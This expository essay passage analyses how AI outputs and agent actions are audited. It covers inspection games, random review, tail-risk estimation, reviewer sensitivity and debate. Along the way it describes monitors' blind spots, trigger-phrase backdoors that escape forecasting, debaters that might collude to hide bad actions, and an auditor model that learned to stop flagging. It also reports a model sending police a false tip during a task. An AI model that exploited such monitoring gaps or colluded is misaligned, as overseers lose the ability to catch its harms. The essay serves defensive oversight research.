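Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to training language models. One model, the *solver*, answers questions. A second, the *auditor*, decides which answers to send to a judge, which could be a human, a debate between models or some other expensive check. The solver gets a lower reward if the judge finds its answer bad.

In the simplest case, the judge is always right and every answer has the same chance of review. Training then discourages bad answers if

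audit rate × penalty gap > gain from a bad answer.

The *penalty gap* is how much less reward an answer gets if the judge rejects it than if it passes or goes unreviewed. The gain is whatever else favours bad answers, such as earlier training that rewarded persuasive guesses over admissions of ignorance. If the gain is 1 and the penalty gap is 10, the audit rate must be above 10% for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

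If the judge makes mistakes, the left side is multiplied by the share of bad answers it catches minus the share of good answers it wrongly flags. A judge that catches 60% and wrongly flags 10% halves the effect of each review, so the audit rate must be above 20%. False flags weaken deterrence because a good answer also risks the penalty. The solver's mistakes weaken it further. If 10% of attempts at a good answer turn out bad, and 10% of attempts at a bad answer turn out good, the required rate rises to 25%.

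An auditor model that flags suspicious answers can direct the judge's attention, but training may also teach it to stop flagging. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that adds random review:

1. The solver answers or abstains.
2. The auditor model flags the answer or lets it pass.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model can see it.
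4. If the judge condemns an unflagged answer, the penalty can fall on both the solver and the auditor model.

Every submitted answer now has some chance of being reviewed, even if the auditor model flags nothing. We can therefore also use the random reviews to estimate the auditor model's miss rate, as long as we weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its probability of review and don't count unreviewed answers as correct.

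A positive chance of review does not guarantee deterrence. The condition now depends on how often bad and good answers reach the judge:

penalty gap × (share of bad answers condemned − share of good answers condemned) > gain.

The table applies this to the imperfect judge above, with a penalty gap of 10, and assumes that its accuracy is the same on flagged and unflagged answers. Each entry is the expected extra penalty for a bad answer, which must be above 1 to deter:

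| What the auditor model flags | 5% random review | 25% random review |
|---|---|---|
| Half of bad answers, 5% of good ones | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Half of good answers, no bad ones | −0.2 | 0.9 |

A random review rate of 5% is more than enough when the auditor model is useful. If the auditor model stops flagging answers, the developer would need either a rate above 20% or, at the 5% rate, a penalty gap above 40. If it flags good answers instead of bad ones, even a 25% rate is not enough. A developer who relies on random review for deterrence should therefore set the rate high enough to deter even when the auditor model has stopped working, and use the random reviews to check whether it has.

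### The solver-auditor experiments

Agarwal and colleagues have analysed this protocol but not run it. Their experiments used programming tasks, where automated tests can check every answer, so they did not need to choose which answers to review.

In these experiments, the solver and the auditor both began as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. The two took turns training over 80 rounds. A controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for each round and updated its choices based on how well the pair then performed on held-out tasks.

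The main measure was the *hallucination rate*, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. With the controller, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out tasks. It ended at 59.8% with one fixed set of rewards, 60.8% with a simpler fixed set, and 62.2% when only the solver was trained. The controller's final rate was 52% lower than the best of these. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with the controller, 32% lower than the 84% with the simpler fixed rewards.

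Part of the improvement came from the solver answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with the controller abstained so much that it solved fewer problems than the one trained with the simpler fixed rewards. The abstentions were selective, though. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the solver to answer every held-out task, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks. A solver that trained alone with a small reward for abstaining skipped 97.5% of the tasks. Its hallucination rate fell to 1%, but it answered too few tasks to be useful.

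It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. Over the 80 rounds, it used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, which is close to rotating through them. The comparisons did not include random rotation, and each method had only one training run. The results suggest that changing the rewards during training can help, but not that the controller chose them well.

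In the run with the first fixed set of rewards, the auditor model was abstaining 99.7% of the time after 46 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the inspection game's central problem: the auditor model gains less by checking as the solver improves.

The rewards are another possible explanation. On held-out tasks, the solver was still submitting wrong programs in about 60% of samples at the end of that run, so there were plenty of bugs to find. But the auditor model lost 1 point for a false alarm, 2 for an invalid test, and none for staying silent about a wrong program. Unless it was good at writing tests, silence was the safest policy even when most programs were wrong.

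Because the auditor model flagged nothing, the solver also no longer had a reason to abstain. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong program that the auditor model caught scored −1, and a wrong program that it missed scored 0.1, the same as abstaining. With no risk of being caught, the solver could never score lower by submitting a program than by abstaining. On a task it had a 20% chance of solving, abstaining would have had a higher expected score only if the auditor model caught more than about 20% of wrong programs.

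### Penalties and trained models

Agarwal and colleagues define incentives operationally. They call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, and the model does not need to reason about rewards. This is their reply to the objection that a language model may have no stable preferences, and may not know the audit rate or care about the penalty.

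This reply makes the theory testable but also limits it, because checks deter in this sense only while they feed back into training. After a developer freezes a model's weights, further checks cannot change its behaviour unless someone uses the results to retrain it or mentions the checks in its instructions.

Becker's policy of rare checks and large penalties is also less attractive for a system in training, because a penalty that never occurs during training can't change the system's behaviour. Suppose a bad behaviour appears in one answer in 100, and the judge reviews 1% of answers. A training run of 10,000 answers will include one review of the behaviour on average, but about 37% of runs will include none. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for payments based on random audits. Dividing each audited payment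 by the audit rate keeps the average incentive the same, but makes the variance inversely proportional to the rate.

Some training algorithms also limit the effect of a larger penalty. Agarwal and colleagues used GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt (eight in their case) and scales the rewards by how much they vary within the group. Suppose one of the eight answers is bad. If nobody reviews it, its reward is slightly higher than the other seven, and scaling puts it about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the judge condemns it, it ends up about 2.5 below, whether the penalty gap is 10 or 10,000. In this simple case, training would discourage bad answers only if the judge condemned more than half of them, although the deterrence condition gives a minimum of 10%. The effect will be less extreme in groups with more varied rewards, but a developer cannot assume that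 a larger penalty makes up for fewer checks.

Models can also respond to incentives described in their instructions, without any training. Zhou and colleagues asked language models to report their confidence in a piece of work. When the models were told that the most confident reports would be selected, and that selection was valuable, their average reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible models still exaggerated enough to be selected. Models might respond differently to a warning about audits of harmful actions than to incentives for reporting high confidence.

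Even when penalties change behaviour, they may not change it as intended. Training rewards answers that pass the judge, which can include bad answers the judge misses.

### Allocating scarce oversight

Deterrence theory applies more directly to the people around an AI system, who can lose pay or a contract. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using *Stackelberg security games* to deter them. In these games, as in Blocki and colleagues' model, a defender with limited resources commits to a randomised plan, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing where to strike. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols and allocate security staff.

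Kim and colleagues suggest three uses. The first is auditing the people who supply training data. They cite earlier work which found that corrupting 1% to 5% of the human preference data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. A developer could recheck a random selection of labels, concentrating on those with the most influence on the model. The second is dividing reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law, where errors differ in frequency and harm. The third is assigning models to tasks, given that each model fails in different ways.

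In the second and third uses, the "attacker" may stand for the worst that could happen. The plan then limits the damage without deterring anyone, because the chance of a check does not make an accidental failure less likely.

The proposal contains no experiments, and the method's success in scheduling patrols may not carry over to language models. An airport has a known list of terminals and checkpoints to protect, but a language model can fail in an open-ended number of ways. The method also needs estimates of how much harm each failure would cause and how much an attacker would gain from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are hard to obtain and may change as models and attackers adapt. They also note that real attackers would usually learn only part of the audit plan, but argue that it is safer to assume an attacker knows all of it, because a plan that works under that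 assumption is likely to work against someone who knows less.

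## Rare and sudden failures

A certified miss rate limits how many bad actions went unflagged, but it does not measure how much harm each one did. The 3,000 clean checks in the running example allow for up to 988 misses. If each miss costs $100 to fix, the total is at most $98,800, which a team might accept. If a single bad action can do $10 million of damage, the same certificate allows for losses of up to $9.88 billion. A clean sample cannot show which case applies, because it contains no bad actions whose harm could be measured.

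### How many bad actions can slip through

Suppose an auditor checks each action with probability r, and the system takes k bad actions. The chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

With an audit rate of 2% and 20 bad actions, this is 33%. If 20 actions are enough to do serious damage, the audit will miss all of them two times in three. For a 95% chance of checking at least one, the audit rate has to be 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is the zero-failure formula with the number of bad actions in place of the number of clean checks:

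| Bad actions needed to do the damage | Audit rate required | Checks among 990,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 940,500 |
| 5 | 45% | about 446,000 |
| 20 | 14% | about 138,000 |
| 150 | 2% | about 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |

The auditor's 3,000 checks are therefore adequate against harm that takes about a thousand bad actions, and nearly useless against harm that takes one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if no handful of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Formally, the largest difference a single decision can make, times the number of decisions the system takes before retraining can correct it, must be small compared with everything at stake. If an agent answers customers' emails, can do at most $50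 of harm per email, and sends 1,000 emails before each round of retraining, it can do at most $50,000 of damage before a correction. An agent that can transfer a company's funds might exceed that with its first bad decision.

Random audits suit low-stakes situations, because the harm grows in proportion to the failure rate and there is time to act on the estimate. Whether a situation is low-stakes depends largely on the system's surroundings, which a company can change. For example, backups make deletions reversible. If a spending limit means that stealing a given sum takes 20 transfers instead of one, the audit rate in the table falls from 95% to 14%.

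Reviewers may fail to recognise a bad action when they check it. Even perfect reviewers can't help if the random sample never includes the bad action, or if they finish reviewing it too late.

### When the check comes too late

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each take one bad action in the same minute. With a 2% audit rate, the sample will contain about 20 of these actions, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 600 million. But if reviewers take two days to reach a verdict, all 1,000 actions will have had their effect by then, and a higher audit rate would not change that. The delay also matters when a single agent takes one bad action. If it takes 10,000 actions an hour, it will take another 480,000 while the reviewers work.

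A check made after irreversible harm can certify only what happened. It may still prevent a repeat if the first failure was survivable and someone acts on the result.

A minor incident in 2026 involved a much longer delay. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Had detectives acted on it, even a perfectly accurate review in October could not have undone the consequences.

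A check can prevent irreversible harm only if it happens before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. However, a classifier fast enough to check every action as it happens is itself a cheap signal and can miss attempts. A random audit can measure how often it misses them, but only after those attempts have run. For a small class of very dangerous actions, a team can instead require a human to approve each one before it runs.

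### One failure in a billion

Some failures would be intolerable even at a rate of one in a billion. With delta at 5%, certifying a rate below that takes about three billion trials without a failure. If an automatic check took one second per trial, running the trials one after another would take 95 years. If a human needed five minutes per trial, checking them all would take about 125,000 working years.

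Engineers testing aircraft control software ran into the same limit decades ago. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing could not establish the reliability expected of the most critical systems, about one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

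A long clean record also doesn't justify much confidence that an equally long run of future trials will be clean. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will all be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is still about one half when n is a billion.

No method can lower the zero-failure bound and keep its guarantee, so any stronger claim about rare failures requires an assumption beyond random sampling.

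### Checking where the harm would be greatest

The mildest extra assumption is that the team can tell which actions could cause great harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged actions delete backups, move money or change who has access to a system. A uniform random sample of 3,000 would include only about six of them. The auditor could instead review all 2,000 and use the remaining 1,000 checks on a random sample of the other 988,000.

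If every check is clean, none of the 2,000 dangerous actions was bad, and the auditor can certify that fewer than 0.3% of the rest were. About 2,950 bad actions could still have been missed, three times as many as before. But if the remaining actions can do at most $100 of harm each, the possible loss is about $295,000 instead of $9.88 billion.

Sampling actions by the harm they could do does not require guessing which ones are bad, as sampling by suspicion does. The type of command or the permission it uses may be enough to show what an action could do. The classification can still be wrong. An edit to a configuration file may look trivial but switch off the backups a week later, or ten harmless steps may add up to a harmful one. The auditor would then check those actions at a rate of only 0.1%. Technical limits on what supposedly low-risk actions can do make it safer to rely on the classification.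 The approach also stops working if there are too many dangerous actions to review.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

If a tester sends each prompt to a model only once, a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in 5,000 will usually look safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

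In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures among many more prompts than they test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. They extend the line to make forecasts for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

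For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a harm probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. On this scale, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecasts continue the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Harm probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
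| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which is used to predict the largest values in a large sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line. They also assume that the test is large enough to reach the region where the line holds, and that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

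The main experiment tested four Claude models on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest harm probability of any request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

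The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. That is encouraging for a warning system, but 34% is far above a delta of 5%, and the method does not provide its own margin of error. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any useful instructions requires many sampled answers per prompt. In a smaller test that did estimate the probability of useful instructions, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

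The method's most worrying failure is to miss a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the ten highest scores may not reveal the danger. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would also break the assumption that new prompts resemble the test prompts.

### Making rare answers common

Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 for every prompt is expensive in itself. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then multiply each harmful answer by

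probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the answers to match the original's probabilities. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of an answer. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to a model's possible answers. It matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

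The estimated chance of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on a request's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning.

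Importance sampling is accurate only if the unsafe version readily gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If the original occasionally causes harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, most estimates will be too low and a rare few will be far too high. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples could not reveal such errors at probabilities well below one in 10,000, and some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

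Using the unsafe version doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for a worst-case guarantee. The original model's harmful answers might all be of a kind that the unsafe version never gives, so only samples from the original could rule them out, and the zero-failure formula would give the number needed.

### Estimating from the model's internals

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output without needing to find an example of it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one to four layers. They fed the models random sequences of *tokens* (words and word fragments) and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each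 estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

One method records the model's final activations on many inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent, so that the first part from any input could occur with the second part from any other. Combining 65,536 of each in every possible pairing gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, enough to contain events as rare as one in a billion. The independence assumption can fail, because two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together.

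This method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the output, did better. However, Wu and Hilton scored all the methods after adjusting their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the estimates without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, the importance sampling methods often found no example and estimated the probability as zero, which would be the most dangerous mistake in a safety audit. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

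Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It draws artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to producing the output, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but they varied more from one output to another. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimates. Recombination scored better when that penalty was severe, because its errors were usually overestimates.

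The staged method can fail if the fitted distribution is inaccurate for extreme activations, or if no real text could produce the activations it finds. Parulekar and Liu say the method does not formally certify safety, and they tested it only on the same small models with random input.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from a mathematical description of the inputs instead of samples, and calculate from the network's weights how each layer changes the distribution of activations. In one experiment, this calculation took about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples and estimated probabilities of about two in a million with an error of less than 30%. For probabilities below about one in 5,700, sampling with the same amount of computing is less accurate than guessing zero.

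These networks were much simpler than language models, and their weights were random and untrained. The theory behind the method gives its average accuracy over such weights, so the method could still be inaccurate on a particular network. The theory also assumes that inputs follow a known formula, which users' requests do not. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks, or to networks whose weights an adversary chose, would require information about how the weights were produced.

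## When the expensive check is itself wrong

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every bad action they check and never condemn a good one. Even methods that model a cheap judge's errors in detail tend to assume this. Shen and colleagues, for example, define a failure as whatever an "oracle", such as a human expert, labels as one. But experts make mistakes, so a clean sample bounds only the share of unflagged actions that the reviewers *would condemn*. To say anything about the share that is bad, the auditor also needs to know how reliable the reviewers are.

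### Bad cases that reviewers miss

The *sensitivity* of the check, written s, is the probability that it recognises a bad case as bad. If a share p of the unflagged actions is bad, reviewers would condemn at least s × p of them. If the sample shows that they would condemn less than u, then s × p is below u, and so

p < u / s.

Wrongly condemning good actions doesn't break this inequality, because it only raises the share that reviewers condemn. With delta at 5% and a known sensitivity, the running example becomes:

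| Sensitivity | Bound after 3,000 clean checks | Misses allowed | Clean checks needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 988 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 1,235 | about 3,740 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1,976 | about 5,990 |
| 20% | 0.50% | 4,940 | about 15,000 |

In practice the auditor has to estimate s, and that estimate can also be wrong. The chances of the two errors add up, so the auditor divides delta between them. Suppose reviewers see 100 cases known to be bad and recognise 88. With 2.5% for each estimate, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on sensitivity is 80%, the 3,000 clean checks give a u of 0.123%, and the certified miss rate is 0.154%. An uneven split, with 4% for the sample and 1% for the sensitivity, lowers the certified miss rate to 0.137%. The auditor must choose the split before seeing any results.

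Certified recall may not change when reviewers miss some bad actions. If they recognise only 80% of bad actions, the flagged actions contained 500 bad ones rather than the 400 reviewers found, and the upper limit on unflagged bad actions rises in the same proportion, from 988 to 1,235. Recall is therefore still at least 29%. This calculation holds only if reviewers recognise the same share of bad actions among flagged and unflagged actions and never mark a good action as bad, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

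### Good cases that reviewers condemn

Suppose the monitor misses nothing, but reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of good actions. A sample of 3,000 will then contain about 30 false alarms, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 12 trillion. With 30 condemned actions, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1.35%, more than 13 times the target.

To subtract the false alarms, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does for a cheap judge, the auditor would need a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1%, detecting a true rate of 0.1% would require an estimate accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would take over 100,000 cases known to be good.

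A second review of the condemned actions takes much less work. If the second reviewers also wrongly condemn 1% of good actions, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers', 0.3 false alarms will remain on average, and the sample has a 74% chance of having none. In practice, an action that looks suspicious to one reviewer will often look suspicious to another, so more false alarms will remain.

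The second review also misses some bad actions. If the first reviewers recognise 80% of bad actions and the second recognise 90% of those, the overall sensitivity is 72%, and a u of 0.1% gives a bound of 0.139%. The auditor should fix the rules for the second review in advance and apply them to every condemned action. Otherwise, someone who wants a certificate can keep asking for another opinion until the condemned actions are cleared.

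### Testing reviewers with planted cases

To estimate sensitivity, the auditor can mix known bad cases, called *planted cases*, into the reviewers' work and count how many they recognise. The auditor leaves these cases out when calculating u. If reviewers recognise all of 17 planted cases, the auditor can conclude, with delta at 2.5%, that their sensitivity on such cases is at least 80%.

The sensitivity an auditor measures depends on which errors are planted. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The models found the first set of errors too easily for the test to be useful, so Litvak made subtler ones, many of them by deleting text, and the best system caught 71. An auditor could have certified a high sensitivity with the first set and a mediocre one with the second.

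The size of the error matters too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If an auditor plants mostly large errors and the real ones are mostly small, the estimate of s will be too high.

A reviewer might also catch a planted error because it fits poorly with the surrounding text, without understanding the error itself. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into AI conference papers. Human raters examined 50 of them and judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

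Real failures may overstate sensitivity just as planted cases do, because a real failure gets into the auditor's collection only if somebody recognised it. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions have the same problem.

During the test, reviewers have to work as they usually do. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that asked for verification. A test that used the second prompt would overstate the sensitivity of reviews made with the first by a factor of nearly two. Human reviewers may also read more carefully if they suspect a test.

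Sensitivity can also depend on which model wrote the answers. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a Youden's J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from its own family. The shared family probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Mistral Large showed a similar one, and Gemma 4 31B judged both models about equally well on mathematics questions.

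I would therefore treat a sensitivity measured on planted cases as an assumption, and state that the certificate holds if real bad actions are no harder to recognise than the planted ones.

### Random mistakes and shared blind spots

Adding reviewers helps if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer independently recognises 80% of bad actions and wrongly condemns 1% of good ones. If three reviewers read every sampled action and the majority decides, the share of bad actions caught rises to about 90%, and the expected number of false alarms in 3,000 good actions falls from 30 to about one.

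Now suppose instead that reviewers recognise 80% of bad actions because the other 20% are of a kind none of them recognises. A single reviewer's score is the same as before, but a hundred reviewers would still miss that 20%.

Litvak's results contain a good deal of the second kind of error. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, although Litvak did not try varying the models' randomness settings. Different systems complemented each other and together caught 93 of the 100 errors, but all eleven systems in the main results missed the other seven. If the systems had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak measured, the expected number missed by all eleven would have been about 0.015.

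All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

A monitor and its human reviewers could share a blind spot of this kind. Suppose the agent is supposed to make a backup before changing certain files, but in 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged actions it changed them without one, and no other unflagged actions are bad. Each change looks normal in the log, so the monitor didn't flag it. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions will contain about six of these changes, and the reviewers, who read the same log, will pass them all. The auditor will certify a miss rate below 0.1%, or below 0.125% after allowing for a sensitivity of 80% measured on other kinds of planted cases, even though the true rate is 0.2%.

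A larger sample makes the certificate more misleading. If reviewers read all 990,000 actions, they would condemn none, and the bound would fall to zero while the true rate stayed at 0.2%. The formula u/s is still correct, but it gives no bound here because the sensitivity for these actions is zero.

If the reviewers and the monitor share even part of a blind spot, the reviewers will miss a larger share of the unflagged bad actions than their overall sensitivity suggests, because the monitor has already removed many of the easy cases. Suppose an agent takes 625 bad actions, of which 500 are visible in the log and 125 are not. Reviewers recognise all the visible ones and none of the hidden ones, so their overall sensitivity is 80%. If the monitor flags 400 of the visible ones, 100 visible and 125 hidden bad actions remain unflagged, and the reviewers' sensitivity on those is only 44%. A u of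 0.1% then gives a bound of 0.225%, rather than the 0.125% implied by a sensitivity of 80%. If the monitor had flagged 475 of the visible ones, the reviewers' sensitivity on the rest would be 17%.

An auditor should therefore run the monitor on the planted cases first and estimate s from those it does not flag. This corrects for the selection, but only for kinds of bad action that somebody thought to plant. Litvak considers a similar adjustment for each type of error. If systems catch 10% of the errors of one type, one would assume that there are ten times as many as they found. Litvak notes that this fails for types that no system can catch.

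The best way to find a blind spot is to use a check that works differently. In the backup example, someone could inspect the backup server instead of the log. Combining different reviewers can also help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors that six AI reviewing systems detected in astrophysics papers, so their misses overlapped only in part. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs. This is a reason to use a mixed panel, although it does not show that both groups were right.

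### How reliable expert judgement is

In the *EduPanel* study, experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Reviewers with those error rates would produce about 300 false alarms in a sample of 3,000. Even if a perfect second review removed all of them, a u of 0.1% would support a bound no tighter than 0.23%, because the first reviewers would still have missed 56% of the errors. Reviewers of agent actions may do better, since deciding whether an agent deleted a file is less subjective than rating teaching videos.

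A strong model used in place of the experts can also be wrong. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) compared judges that decided whether a model's answer had flagged a danger. The paper predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77% of answers. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. Any mistakes they shared would add to that, and measuring agreement cannot reveal them. The study also had to discard a file of human labels that duplicated another file, which would have looked like perfect agreement.

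A model can also make one kind of mistake more often than another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers. It rejected 41 comments that both expert annotators considered correct and accepted 13 that both considered incorrect. It was more likely to dismiss human-written comments on partial evidence than AI-written ones.

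Some questions have no agreed answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better, a question that matters for automating AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

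Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident after discussion. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, which was true for only 50 of the pairs.

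Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, with 60%. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce on so few pairs. Those two were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so general progress in AI has not reliably made models better judges of these proposals.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies about 23% on the other 18. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to. Asking the same model many times would not remove this bias.

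The human labels have limits too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and suggested that neither they nor the models had enough resources for a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more time might fix. More careful reading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

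It is reasonable to filter uncertain judgements out of a benchmark, but an auditor cannot filter them out of a random sample. If reviewers set aside the actions they find hard to judge, the certificate no longer covers such actions. The auditor would have to count those actions as bad, as election auditors do with missing ballots, or limit the claim to clear cases.

### Debate and assisted review

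An AI assistant could improve the expensive check by pointing reviewers to the parts of a transcript that deserve attention, but it could also mislead them. In *EduPanel*, experts saw the AI's ratings before deciding whether to revise their own, and 17% of the revised ratings on items with planted errors counted as misdirected. An assistant built on the same model as the monitor is a particularly poor choice because it is likely to miss the same things.

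Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge for opposite answers to a question, such as whether an agent's action was harmful. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to settle one small claim. In an idealised mathematical model, if both sides play optimally, a judge with limited computing power can correctly answer much harder questions than they could alone.

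This guarantee assumes that the judge gets the final small claim right, and that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. A long argument may contain an error that neither debater can find. The debaters must also really compete. If both are copies of the agent under review, they might avoid mentioning a bad action. They also need access to the relevant facts. If the log does not show whether a backup exists, arguing about the log will not reveal that the backup is missing.

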